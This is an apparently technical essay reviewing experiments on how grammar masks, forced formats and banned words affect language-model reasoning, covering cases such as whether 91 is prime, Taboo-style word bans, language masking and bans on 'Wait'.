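The model did better in the enforced JSON mode than with the long prompt, so enforcement alone doesn't explain these scores. The forced tool call was different because the model could write nothing before it. When the tool was optional, the model scored 57%, mostly by not using it. But the 328 tokens under the forced call are far more than a bare answer needs, so the model seems to have put some working inside the call, where it did little good.

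GPT-4o provides the clearest evidence that a model needed written steps to reach its answers. It scored 17.0% when asked for a JSON object containing only the answer, 56.3% when it reasoned in prose, and 58.7% when the prompt added a single reasoning field to the JSON. The model therefore needed the written steps on roughly four problems in ten. Haiku scored 89.7% with the answer-only prompt, but it was free to write out its working before the JSON, so its score doesn't show that it solved the problems without written steps.

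The study also had models reason freely before filling in the JSON. Haiku's score rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%. The study presents this as evidence that reasoning and formatting compete when a model does both at once. However, the JSON in this condition had far fewer fields. In other runs with similar fields and no separate reasoning phase, Haiku scored 86.0% and GPT-4o-mini 47.1%. The simpler JSON could therefore explain all of Haiku's gain but only about half of GPT-4o-mini's, so reasoning first may well have helped GPT-4o-mini.

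### Drafting first and masking afterwards

Reddy and colleagues tested the same idea with a real grammar mask. The model first writes an unrestricted draft. The software then adds the draft to the context and applies the mask while the model writes the final output. On school-level maths, this raised the score of a model with one billion weights from 15.2% to 39.0%, and the score of a model with 14 billion weights from 86.4% to 95.2%.

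The JSON schema that Reddy and colleagues used had a list of steps before the answer, so the mask left the model some room for working. They attribute the losses without a draft to low feasible mass, meaning that the model gave little probability to the tokens the mask allowed. In their tests, most of the loss came from the mask rather than the prompt. Writing a draft first makes the required format more probable before the mask is applied, but it also gives the model more forward passes. When they gave both methods the same total number of tokens, the gain from drafting fell from 23.2 points to 3.4 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems.

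In one of their problems, the grammar allowed only a formula. A woman buys a packet of plastic spoons, her husband brings $n_1$ more, she uses $n_2$ while cooking, and a given total is left. The model had to find how many spoons were in the packet. Under the mask alone, it reversed both signs and answered total − $n_2$ + $n_1$. When it wrote a free draft first, it called the unknown number $x$, wrote $x + n_1 - n_2 = \text{total}$, and solved for $x$ correctly. It then copied the result into the masked output.

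In the masked stage, the models did little more than copy the answer from their drafts. Reddy and colleagues found that, across four models, the masked answer was right in 73% to 84% of cases after a correct draft, but in at most 3.3% after a wrong one. The models did their thinking in the draft and then reported it under the mask, not always accurately. Masking at that point may garble a thought, but it is too late to prevent it.

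*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) combines free and masked writing in a single reply. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and the software applies the mask from then on. In the paper's example, the mask allows only "Yes" or "No".

Two versions of the mask differed only in when it could start, which makes them a good test of whether the working matters. In the first, either an opening brace or the token that ends a reply could start the mask. Braces can also appear in the middle of working, and when one did, the mask cut the reasoning short. In the second, only the end token could start the mask, so it began when the model was about to stop anyway. The first version did over 30% worse on school-level maths, while the difference on classification tasks was minimal.

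Nguyen and colleagues' headline comparison is weaker evidence. They report 77.9% for Llama 3 8B with the end-token trigger and 48.9% with "constrained" decoding. But Tam and colleagues got exactly 48.9% in 2024 by only asking the same model for JSON, and Nguyen and colleagues reuse some of that study's scores. The lower figure was therefore probably not measured with a mask.

Current systems with a separate reasoning phase can start the mask when the model produces the marker that closes that phase. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) describes a system that does this. The model reasons freely, then labels passages in a text while the mask makes it copy the text exactly. If a model skipped its reasoning, it would never produce the closing marker and the mask would never start. For some models, the software therefore limits the first token to one that opens the reasoning or one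 that fits the answer format. If a model runs out of tokens while still reasoning, the answer is left empty.

Exempting the reasoning from the mask doesn't always prevent a loss of accuracy. Reddy and colleagues tested a small reasoning model that scored 63.2% on competition problems without a mask and 51.2% when the mask applied only to its answer. When a second small model put the first model's draft into the required format instead, the score was 62.6%. One possible explanation is that the first model normally kept working through the problem in its answer.

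### The 91 example with its working restored

The invented numbers for "Is 91 prime?" now need one addition. Suppose that when the model begins with "Let", its written check leads to "No" 95% of the time. The probability of a right answer is the sum, over the ways the reply can begin, of the probability of each beginning times the chance that it leads to "No":

$$0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.06 \times 1 + 0.20 \times 0 = 0.725$$

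If we count the remaining 4% of replies as wrong, the free model is right about 73% of the time and the masked model 23%. Out of 100 free replies, 70 would begin with the check, and about 67 of those would end in the right answer. If the same 70 replies had to begin with "Yes" or "No", about 16 would be right. Starting the mask only after the check would bring the score back to about 73%.

In this example, the mask prevented a thought, in the sense that the content never arose. The first pass favoured "Yes", so the model had not concluded at that point that 91 is not prime. When it wrote out the check, it nearly always reached that conclusion. The mask stopped the passes that would have carried out the check, and nothing else in the masked reply could replace them. Even when the masked model answers "No", it has not checked. If the high score for "Let" reflects something like an intention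 to check, the mask blocked that intention too.

### Whether the network could have done the work silently

One objection is that the network could find the factors in a single pass, as Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin without writing "Texas".

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave two large open models short chains of equations in which each value depends on an earlier one. DeepSeek V3 solved 31% when it had to answer at once, and up to 61% when meaningless dots were placed between the question and the answer. The researchers could read the intermediate values from the activations at the dots. Replacing those activations with ones from a similar problem made that problem's answer much more likely, which shows that the model was using what it computed at the dots, though it gave the other answer outright in only 6.4% of cases.

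Brauer and colleagues also compared the activations with no dots, with dots and with written reasoning. With no dots, the intermediate values appeared one after another in successive layers of a single pass. With dots, they appeared in the same order but spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. In these problems, then, the network did the work as it wrote the steps, rather than finishing it at the start and reporting it afterward.

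Dots are also a poor substitute for written steps. They give the network more positions to work in parallel, but they don't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes a way to measure this limit, based on an idea from Google DeepMind. The measure is the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something a person can read, such as written text. Adding dots doesn't lengthen the chain through the layers. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), models did better with meaningless tokens than when answering at once, but not as well as with written reasoning, and on one arithmetic task the tokens gave no benefit. A mask that allows only yes or no would forbid the dots too, leaving the model a single pass.

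That pass could have found 7 and 13 without using them. Brauer and colleagues saw something similar when DeepSeek V3 had to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. In the replies it got wrong, both numbers were often present in the activations at the dots, but their sum was not. If the same happened with 91, the model had the factors in some form when the mask acted, so the mask did not prevent a thought of them. It would still have prevented the conclusion that 91 is not prime. The silent-work objection succeeds fully only if the network had also reached that conclusion, and then the higher score for "Yes" would be hard to explain.

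How often a yes-or-no mask prevents a thought therefore depends on what the model can do in one pass. Models are improving at this, but more slowly than at tasks where they can write out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, measures tasks by how long they take people. It finds that the length of task models can manage without written reasoning has doubled about half as fast as an earlier study found for software tasks with written reasoning. It concludes that most gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning. However, a strong current model may well already know the factors of a number as small as 91. If it does, "No" would score far above "Yes" in the first pass, and the same mask would remove only the explanation.

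## Whether an idea survives when its words are banned

Banning one word restricts a model much less than a mask that permits only "Yes" and "No". If a developer bans only "Let", the model can still begin "Checking the factors, 91 is 7 times 13", so the ban has blocked only one wording of the thought. But if the model instead writes "Yes" and stops, banning that one word has kept the whole check out of the reply.

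Which of these happens depends on how the model spreads its probability over the wordings. In the 91 example, "Let" has a probability of 0.70, and all openings other than "Let", "Yes" and "No" share 0.04. Suppose that "Yes" and "No" end the reply and that every other opening leads to the check. Without a ban, the model writes out the check in 74% of replies. Banning "Let" lowers that share to 0.04 ÷ 0.30, or about 13%. If the model had split the same 0.74 more evenly, with 0.40 on "Let" and 0.34 on the other openings, the ban would have lowered the share only to about 57%.

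### Blocking the favourite word

Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding-Level Taboo*, tested how well models perform when a mask repeatedly blocks the word they were about to write. Whenever the model's most probable token would start a new word, the mask blocks it, and the model has to write its second most probable token instead. The mask doesn't block tokens that continue a word, and the prompt doesn't mention the mask. Harsher versions block the top two, four or eight tokens.

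The software blocks whichever word the model ranks first at each point, rather than a fixed list of words. A word blocked at one point can therefore appear a little later if the model ranks it second there.

The main measure is retention:

$$R = \frac{\text{problems solved both with and without the mask}}{\text{problems solved without the mask}}$$

A model that solves 80 problems freely, and 60 of those 80 under the mask, has a retention of 75%. Problems that it solves only under the mask don't count. These are the results on grade-school maths problems when the software blocked only the top token:

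| Model | Base version (%) | Tuned version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 48 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15 | 45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39 | 85 |

Instruction tuning made every model except the small Llama much better at finding another way to the answer. Even when the software blocked the top eight tokens, the tuned Qwen2.5-32B still solved 74% of the problems it had solved without blocking, while the base version still solved 13% of its own.

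In the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, the tuned models solved more of the problems even though the mask pushed them further from their preferred text. Kamijo and colleagues measured how much more surprising the forced word was than the model's first choice, using the base-2 logarithm of the first choice's probability divided by the forced word's. If the mask made a model write "Yes" (0.20) instead of "Let" (0.70), this would be 1.8 bits. The tuned versions had the higher average, probably because they put more of their probability on the first choice.

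Kamijo and colleagues note that the mask can miss numerals, because the software recognises a new word by a marker in the token, usually for the space before it. In a maths problem, the numerals are the intermediate results. A model that has to replace words like "so" and "total" but can still write "20" must change much of its phrasing, but it can still write out most of its working. High retention therefore shows that a model doesn't depend on particular connecting words, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if the mask blocked the results themselves.

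The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly failed to carry its reasoning through to an answer. Kamijo and colleagues read its replies to 64 problems that the tuned version solved without the mask but missed with it, and they seldom found a single arithmetic error. Many replies never stated an answer, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of space. In one problem, the model had to average 30 minutes and 20 minutes. Without the mask it answered 25, but with the mask it kept computing that 60/2 is 30 and 30/2 is 15. In another, it rewrote 216 as 200+16, then as 200+10+6, and kept rewriting it until it ran out of space.

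Doubling the length limit didn't help, but using a larger model did. For Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy under the mask was 36% of normal accuracy in the base version and 75% in the tuned version.

These loops don't show that the mask removed the model's idea for the next step. After a few forced words, the model is continuing text it would almost never have written, and that alone may have caused the loops.

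### Where no other wording exists

A model can reword an idea only if there is another way to express it. Python has no synonyms for "return" or "def", and when Kamijo and colleagues applied the mask to a test of writing Python functions, nearly every score was zero. The only success in any condition came from the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which solved one of the 102 problems it had solved without the mask.

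A network may well represent that a function has to return a value while the mask blocks the only word for it. The code fails whether or not it does, so failing the test doesn't show that the models no longer represented what the function should do.

Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. If a model's answer is B and the mask blocks that letter, the model has to write A, C or D. Scores on such questions fell towards chance in models of every size, including those with 72 billion parameters.

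The place where a mask acts can matter more than how much probability it removes. In a separate test on 100 maths problems, the software blocked the top two tokens in the middle of words but not at the beginning. Accuracy fell to between 1% and 5% in all four model families. The tuned Gemma-3-12B got 1% right, compared with 81% when the software blocked the beginnings of words, even though that mask was stronger as measured by surprise. A half-written word usually has only one sensible ending, so a model that has written "multipli" and can't add "cation" will produce a word that doesn't exist and then have to continue from it.

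Gemma could presumably work out these problems equally well in both tests. A collapse in performance under a mask is therefore a poor measure of whether the model had the idea.

### Describing a thing without its usual words

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using certain forbidden words, and the others try to guess it. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had language models play it in Italian with 194 cards from the board game. They enforced the rule by asking the model to avoid the forbidden words, masking those words and their relatives, or weakening the corresponding concepts inside the network. To weaken a concept, they found the feature that responded most strongly to the forbidden word and steered the activations away from it while the model wrote.

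The table shows the results for Gemma 3 4B. The same model then guessed the word from each description, and the last column shows the share of descriptions for which the first token of the right word was among its ten most probable tokens.

| Method | What the prompt contained | Kept the rules (%) | Right word in top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | The word to describe | 34.0 | 24.7 |
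| Asking | The word, the forbidden list and a ban on words with the same root | 91.2 | 11.3 |
| Mask fixed in advance | Not stated | 98.5 | 17.5 |
| Mask applied word by word | Not stated | 96.4 | 17.0 |
| Weakened concepts | The word to describe | 55.7 | 21.1 |

People guessed better than the model, finding the right word from 38% of the masked descriptions, 31% of those written with weakened concepts and 23% of those written when the model had only been told the rule. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a mask pushes the model towards less obvious but more precise paraphrases, while a model that has read the rule writes cautious, uninformative descriptions. They also suggest that weakening the concepts preserves the associations the model needs to write a good description.

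The samples are too small to support much of this. The percentages correspond to 24 right guesses out of 63, 9 out of 29 and 15 out of 64. A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference between masking and asking runs from about −1 to +31 percentage points, so there may be no difference.

Some masked descriptions also gave the answer away, because the mask didn't cover the word on the card, which the rules of the game forbid. Averaged over the models and both kinds of mask, about 10% of masked descriptions contained that word, compared with about 2% when the researchers only asked the models to avoid the forbidden words. If the volunteers saw such descriptions at the same rate, that could explain about half of the nine extra right guesses.

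The descriptions with weakened concepts had a similar advantage, since about 43% of them used a forbidden word or a related one. This makes them weak evidence that a model can convey an idea without its words. Weakening the concepts also disrupted the model's Italian, with 45% of the descriptions that people saw drifting into another language.

The prompts make the comparison even harder. The model read the forbidden words when the researchers asked it to avoid them, but not when they weakened the concepts. The researchers don't say which prompt they used for the masked runs. If they used the prompt without those words, the descriptions could have been duller when the model was asked to comply because it had read a list of banned words, and the mask itself might not have improved the masked descriptions.

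A guessable description is also weaker evidence about the model's thoughts than it seems, because the user's prompt supplied the idea that the model had to express. The ideas behind the forbidden words are more informative, since Gemma used those words or their relatives in about 64% of its unrestricted descriptions. If "saw" is forbidden on the card for "carpenter" and the model writes "a blade with teeth", the idea of a saw has survived the ban on the word. Counting such paraphrases would test directly whether these ideas survive, which guessing rates can't do.

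The mask that the researchers fixed in advance sometimes blocked far more than it was meant to. The card for *accipicchia*, an exclamation of surprise, forbids the phrase *per la miseria*. The software treated *per* ("for") and *la* ("the") as separate forbidden words and blocked 2,171 tokens, including many that only began with the same letters. The word-by-word version avoided this by letting the model finish each word, checking it, and going back only if the word was forbidden.

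### Reasoning in only one language

A mask can also remove a whole language. Most ideas have a translation, so this should mainly change the wording.

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) studied QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that switched to English in 77% of its replies to the Chinese version of MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. When the researchers masked English words but not formulas, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems, which is more than chance would explain.

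One word the model wrote in English was "undefined", for division by zero. Li and colleagues point out that one Chinese equivalent can also mean "meaningless" and another can suggest that nobody has defined the thing yet. Translation may therefore change the meaning slightly, so it isn't always clear whether the same thought has survived.

On 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, the model instead did better when the mask kept it in Chinese. Li and colleagues think the model is stronger in Chinese on such problems but habitually switches to English. They acknowledge that a hard mask may lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to language.

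They then tested single switches by blocking or forcing one at a given position in a reply and comparing the final answers with and without it. On the examination problems, the switch made no difference to whether the answer was right in 2,020 of 2,670 cases, or about three quarters. It helped in 382 and hurt in 268.

In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) masked whole writing systems while models solved logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The mask applied only to the reasoning, so the models could answer in any script. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three models.

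| Language of the puzzle | No mask | Its own script only | Latin script only | Chinese characters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 35 | 5 | 59 | 39 |
| Arabic | 31 | 29 | 45 | 41 |
| Japanese | 32 | 33 | 53 | 31 |
| English | 83 | 82 | 82 | 57 |
| Chinese | 66 | 65 | 56 | 65 |

On Hindi puzzles, masking out the Hindi script raised accuracy from 35% to 59%, while allowing only the Hindi script lowered it to 5%.

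These results suggest that the models had not solved the puzzles before they started writing. A model that already had the solution could have given it once the mask was removed, whatever script it had reasoned in. More likely, writing out the steps helped the models solve the puzzles, as it did in the experiments on working-out, and the models reason much better in some scripts than in others. Some of the failures may have a simpler cause, such as the model never finishing its reasoning.

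Wang and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the activations of earlier layers. When a version of Llama-70B that DeepSeek had trained to reason read a Hindi puzzle, the top token was mostly in Latin script, and Hindi script appeared only in the last layers. This fits the idea that the network holds the content in a form that doesn't depend on the Hindi words, so masking those words couldn't remove it. But the analysis recorded only each token's script, not its meaning, so it can't show that the Latin-script and Hindi tokens expressed the same idea.

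### Banning "Wait" and "Hmm"

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Hmm" before they go back over a step. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) banned both words and others such as "but", "maybe", "check", "verify" and "another". They blocked every token containing a banned word, except unintended matches such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".

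On the 2025 AIME problems, QwQ-32B scored 66.7% without the ban and 68.0% with it, and the ban shortened its reasoning by 31%. The scores of smaller models fell sharply, from 78.0% to 61.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 74.6% to 60.0% for Qwen3-8B, although neither lost more than three points on an easier competition. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training. The smaller models were trained to imitate other models' reasoning, which may make them depend more on the exact phrases, while the larger ones were trained with reinforcement learning. But the two groups of Qwen3 models also differ in size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

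The models still checked their work when words for checking were banned. In one algebra problem, Qwen3-32B still rejected an impossible solution and tested its answer in both original equations. Without the ban, it derived essentially the same result five times.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, used a more selective ban. They found that models often recheck a correct step only to confirm it, and that "Wait" tends to have a lower probability at the start of these checks than at the start of other checks. They therefore blocked "Wait" only where its probability was below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, QwQ-32B wrote 9.1% less, and its average accuracy went from 92.2% to 92.1%.

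Liu and colleagues took points where the model had begun a check and had it continue from each of its eight most likely first words. In one of their examples, all eight led to another check. In others, only some did, and the rest continued the solution. Where all the likely openings lead to a check, banning "Wait" changes very little, because the model's tendency to check doesn't depend on that word. They say that other words can start a necessary check when the mask blocks "Wait", but they only give examples and don't count how often this happens.

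A ban may even improve reasoning for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the banned words. Jehu-Appiah (2026) reports that trivial vocabulary bans improve LLM reasoning more than deep linguistic constraints do. If so, a better score without "Wait" doesn't show that the thoughts that usually follow "Wait" were bad, since any small disturbance might have helped.

### A surviving idea or a new one

When a model solves a maths problem despite a ban, the idea may have been in the network when the mask acted and then come out in other words. Alternatively, later passes may have worked it out afresh from the question, which is still in the context. Retained accuracy doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because every sound derivation leads to the same number.

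Getting the same answer under a ban doesn't show that the model used the same idea. In an example from Wang, Feng and colleagues, the model QvQ-72B watched a video and had to say how a pendulum's energy changes, ignoring friction, when someone adds an object to the experiment. Without the ban, it discussed the conservation of energy at length and decided that the energy stays the same. With the ban, it described the video, never mentioned conservation, and chose the same option. It may have used the principle without writing it down, or it may have guessed.

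The wording of that second reply is better evidence that a meaning can survive. The ban covered "any", "another" and "other". In its English sentences, the model wrote the Chinese word for "any" before "external forces", the Chinese word for "another" before "pendulum", and the Spanish *otros* before "factors". The English words were presumably its first choices. If so, each substitute (or at least its first token) got its score from the same forward pass as the word it replaced, and no later pass had to work out the meaning again.

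In these examples, the idea persists only over a very short distance and only for single words. A word like "any" is neither true nor false, and a network might give similar scores to a word and its translation just because they occur in similar contexts. The examples still show that blocking a word doesn't necessarily block what the model was using it to say.

In a long solution, both explanations are probably right at different points. Brauer and colleagues found that intermediate values appeared in the activations just before the model wrote them. If a mask blocks the word "is" before "20", the network may already have computed 20 and can write it after another word. The final answer, five steps later, probably doesn't exist yet, and later passes will compute it as the model writes in whatever wording the mask allows.

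Open-ended questions would avoid the problem of having only one right answer. Suppose a model usually answers "Think of a food" with "pizza", and a developer bans that word. If the model then describes a flat round of baked dough with tomato and cheese, the ban has removed only the name. If it writes about sushi instead, the ban has also removed the topic from the reply. But even the first result wouldn't prove that the model had pizza in mind when the mask blocked the word, because a model that started over from the same question would probably arrive at pizza again.

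To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the activations, as in the experiment that replaced Texas with California. They could ban "Let", ask whether 91 is prime, and select the replies in which the model gives the factors in other words. If part of the activations stored at the position where the mask acted represents 7 and 13, they could replace it with the corresponding part from the question "Is 119 prime?", where the factors are 7 and 17. They would leave the text and the stored activations for the rest of the question unchanged.

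If the model then wrote "7 times 17", the content that guided the new wording must already have been present when the mask was applied. If it still wrote "7 times 13", the model had probably worked out the factors from the question in later passes, although the network might also have kept a second copy elsewhere. Repeating the swap at later positions would show where the factors begin to matter. The researchers would also need a control that changes the activations by the same amount in an irrelevant direction, in case any disturbance spoils the arithmetic.

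Another test would stop the later passes from reading the question and leave them only the activations from the position where the mask acted. If the model could still give the factors, it must have had them by then. A failure would be weaker evidence, because without the question the model may lack the information about what it is supposed to write. None of the experiments with banned words included either test.
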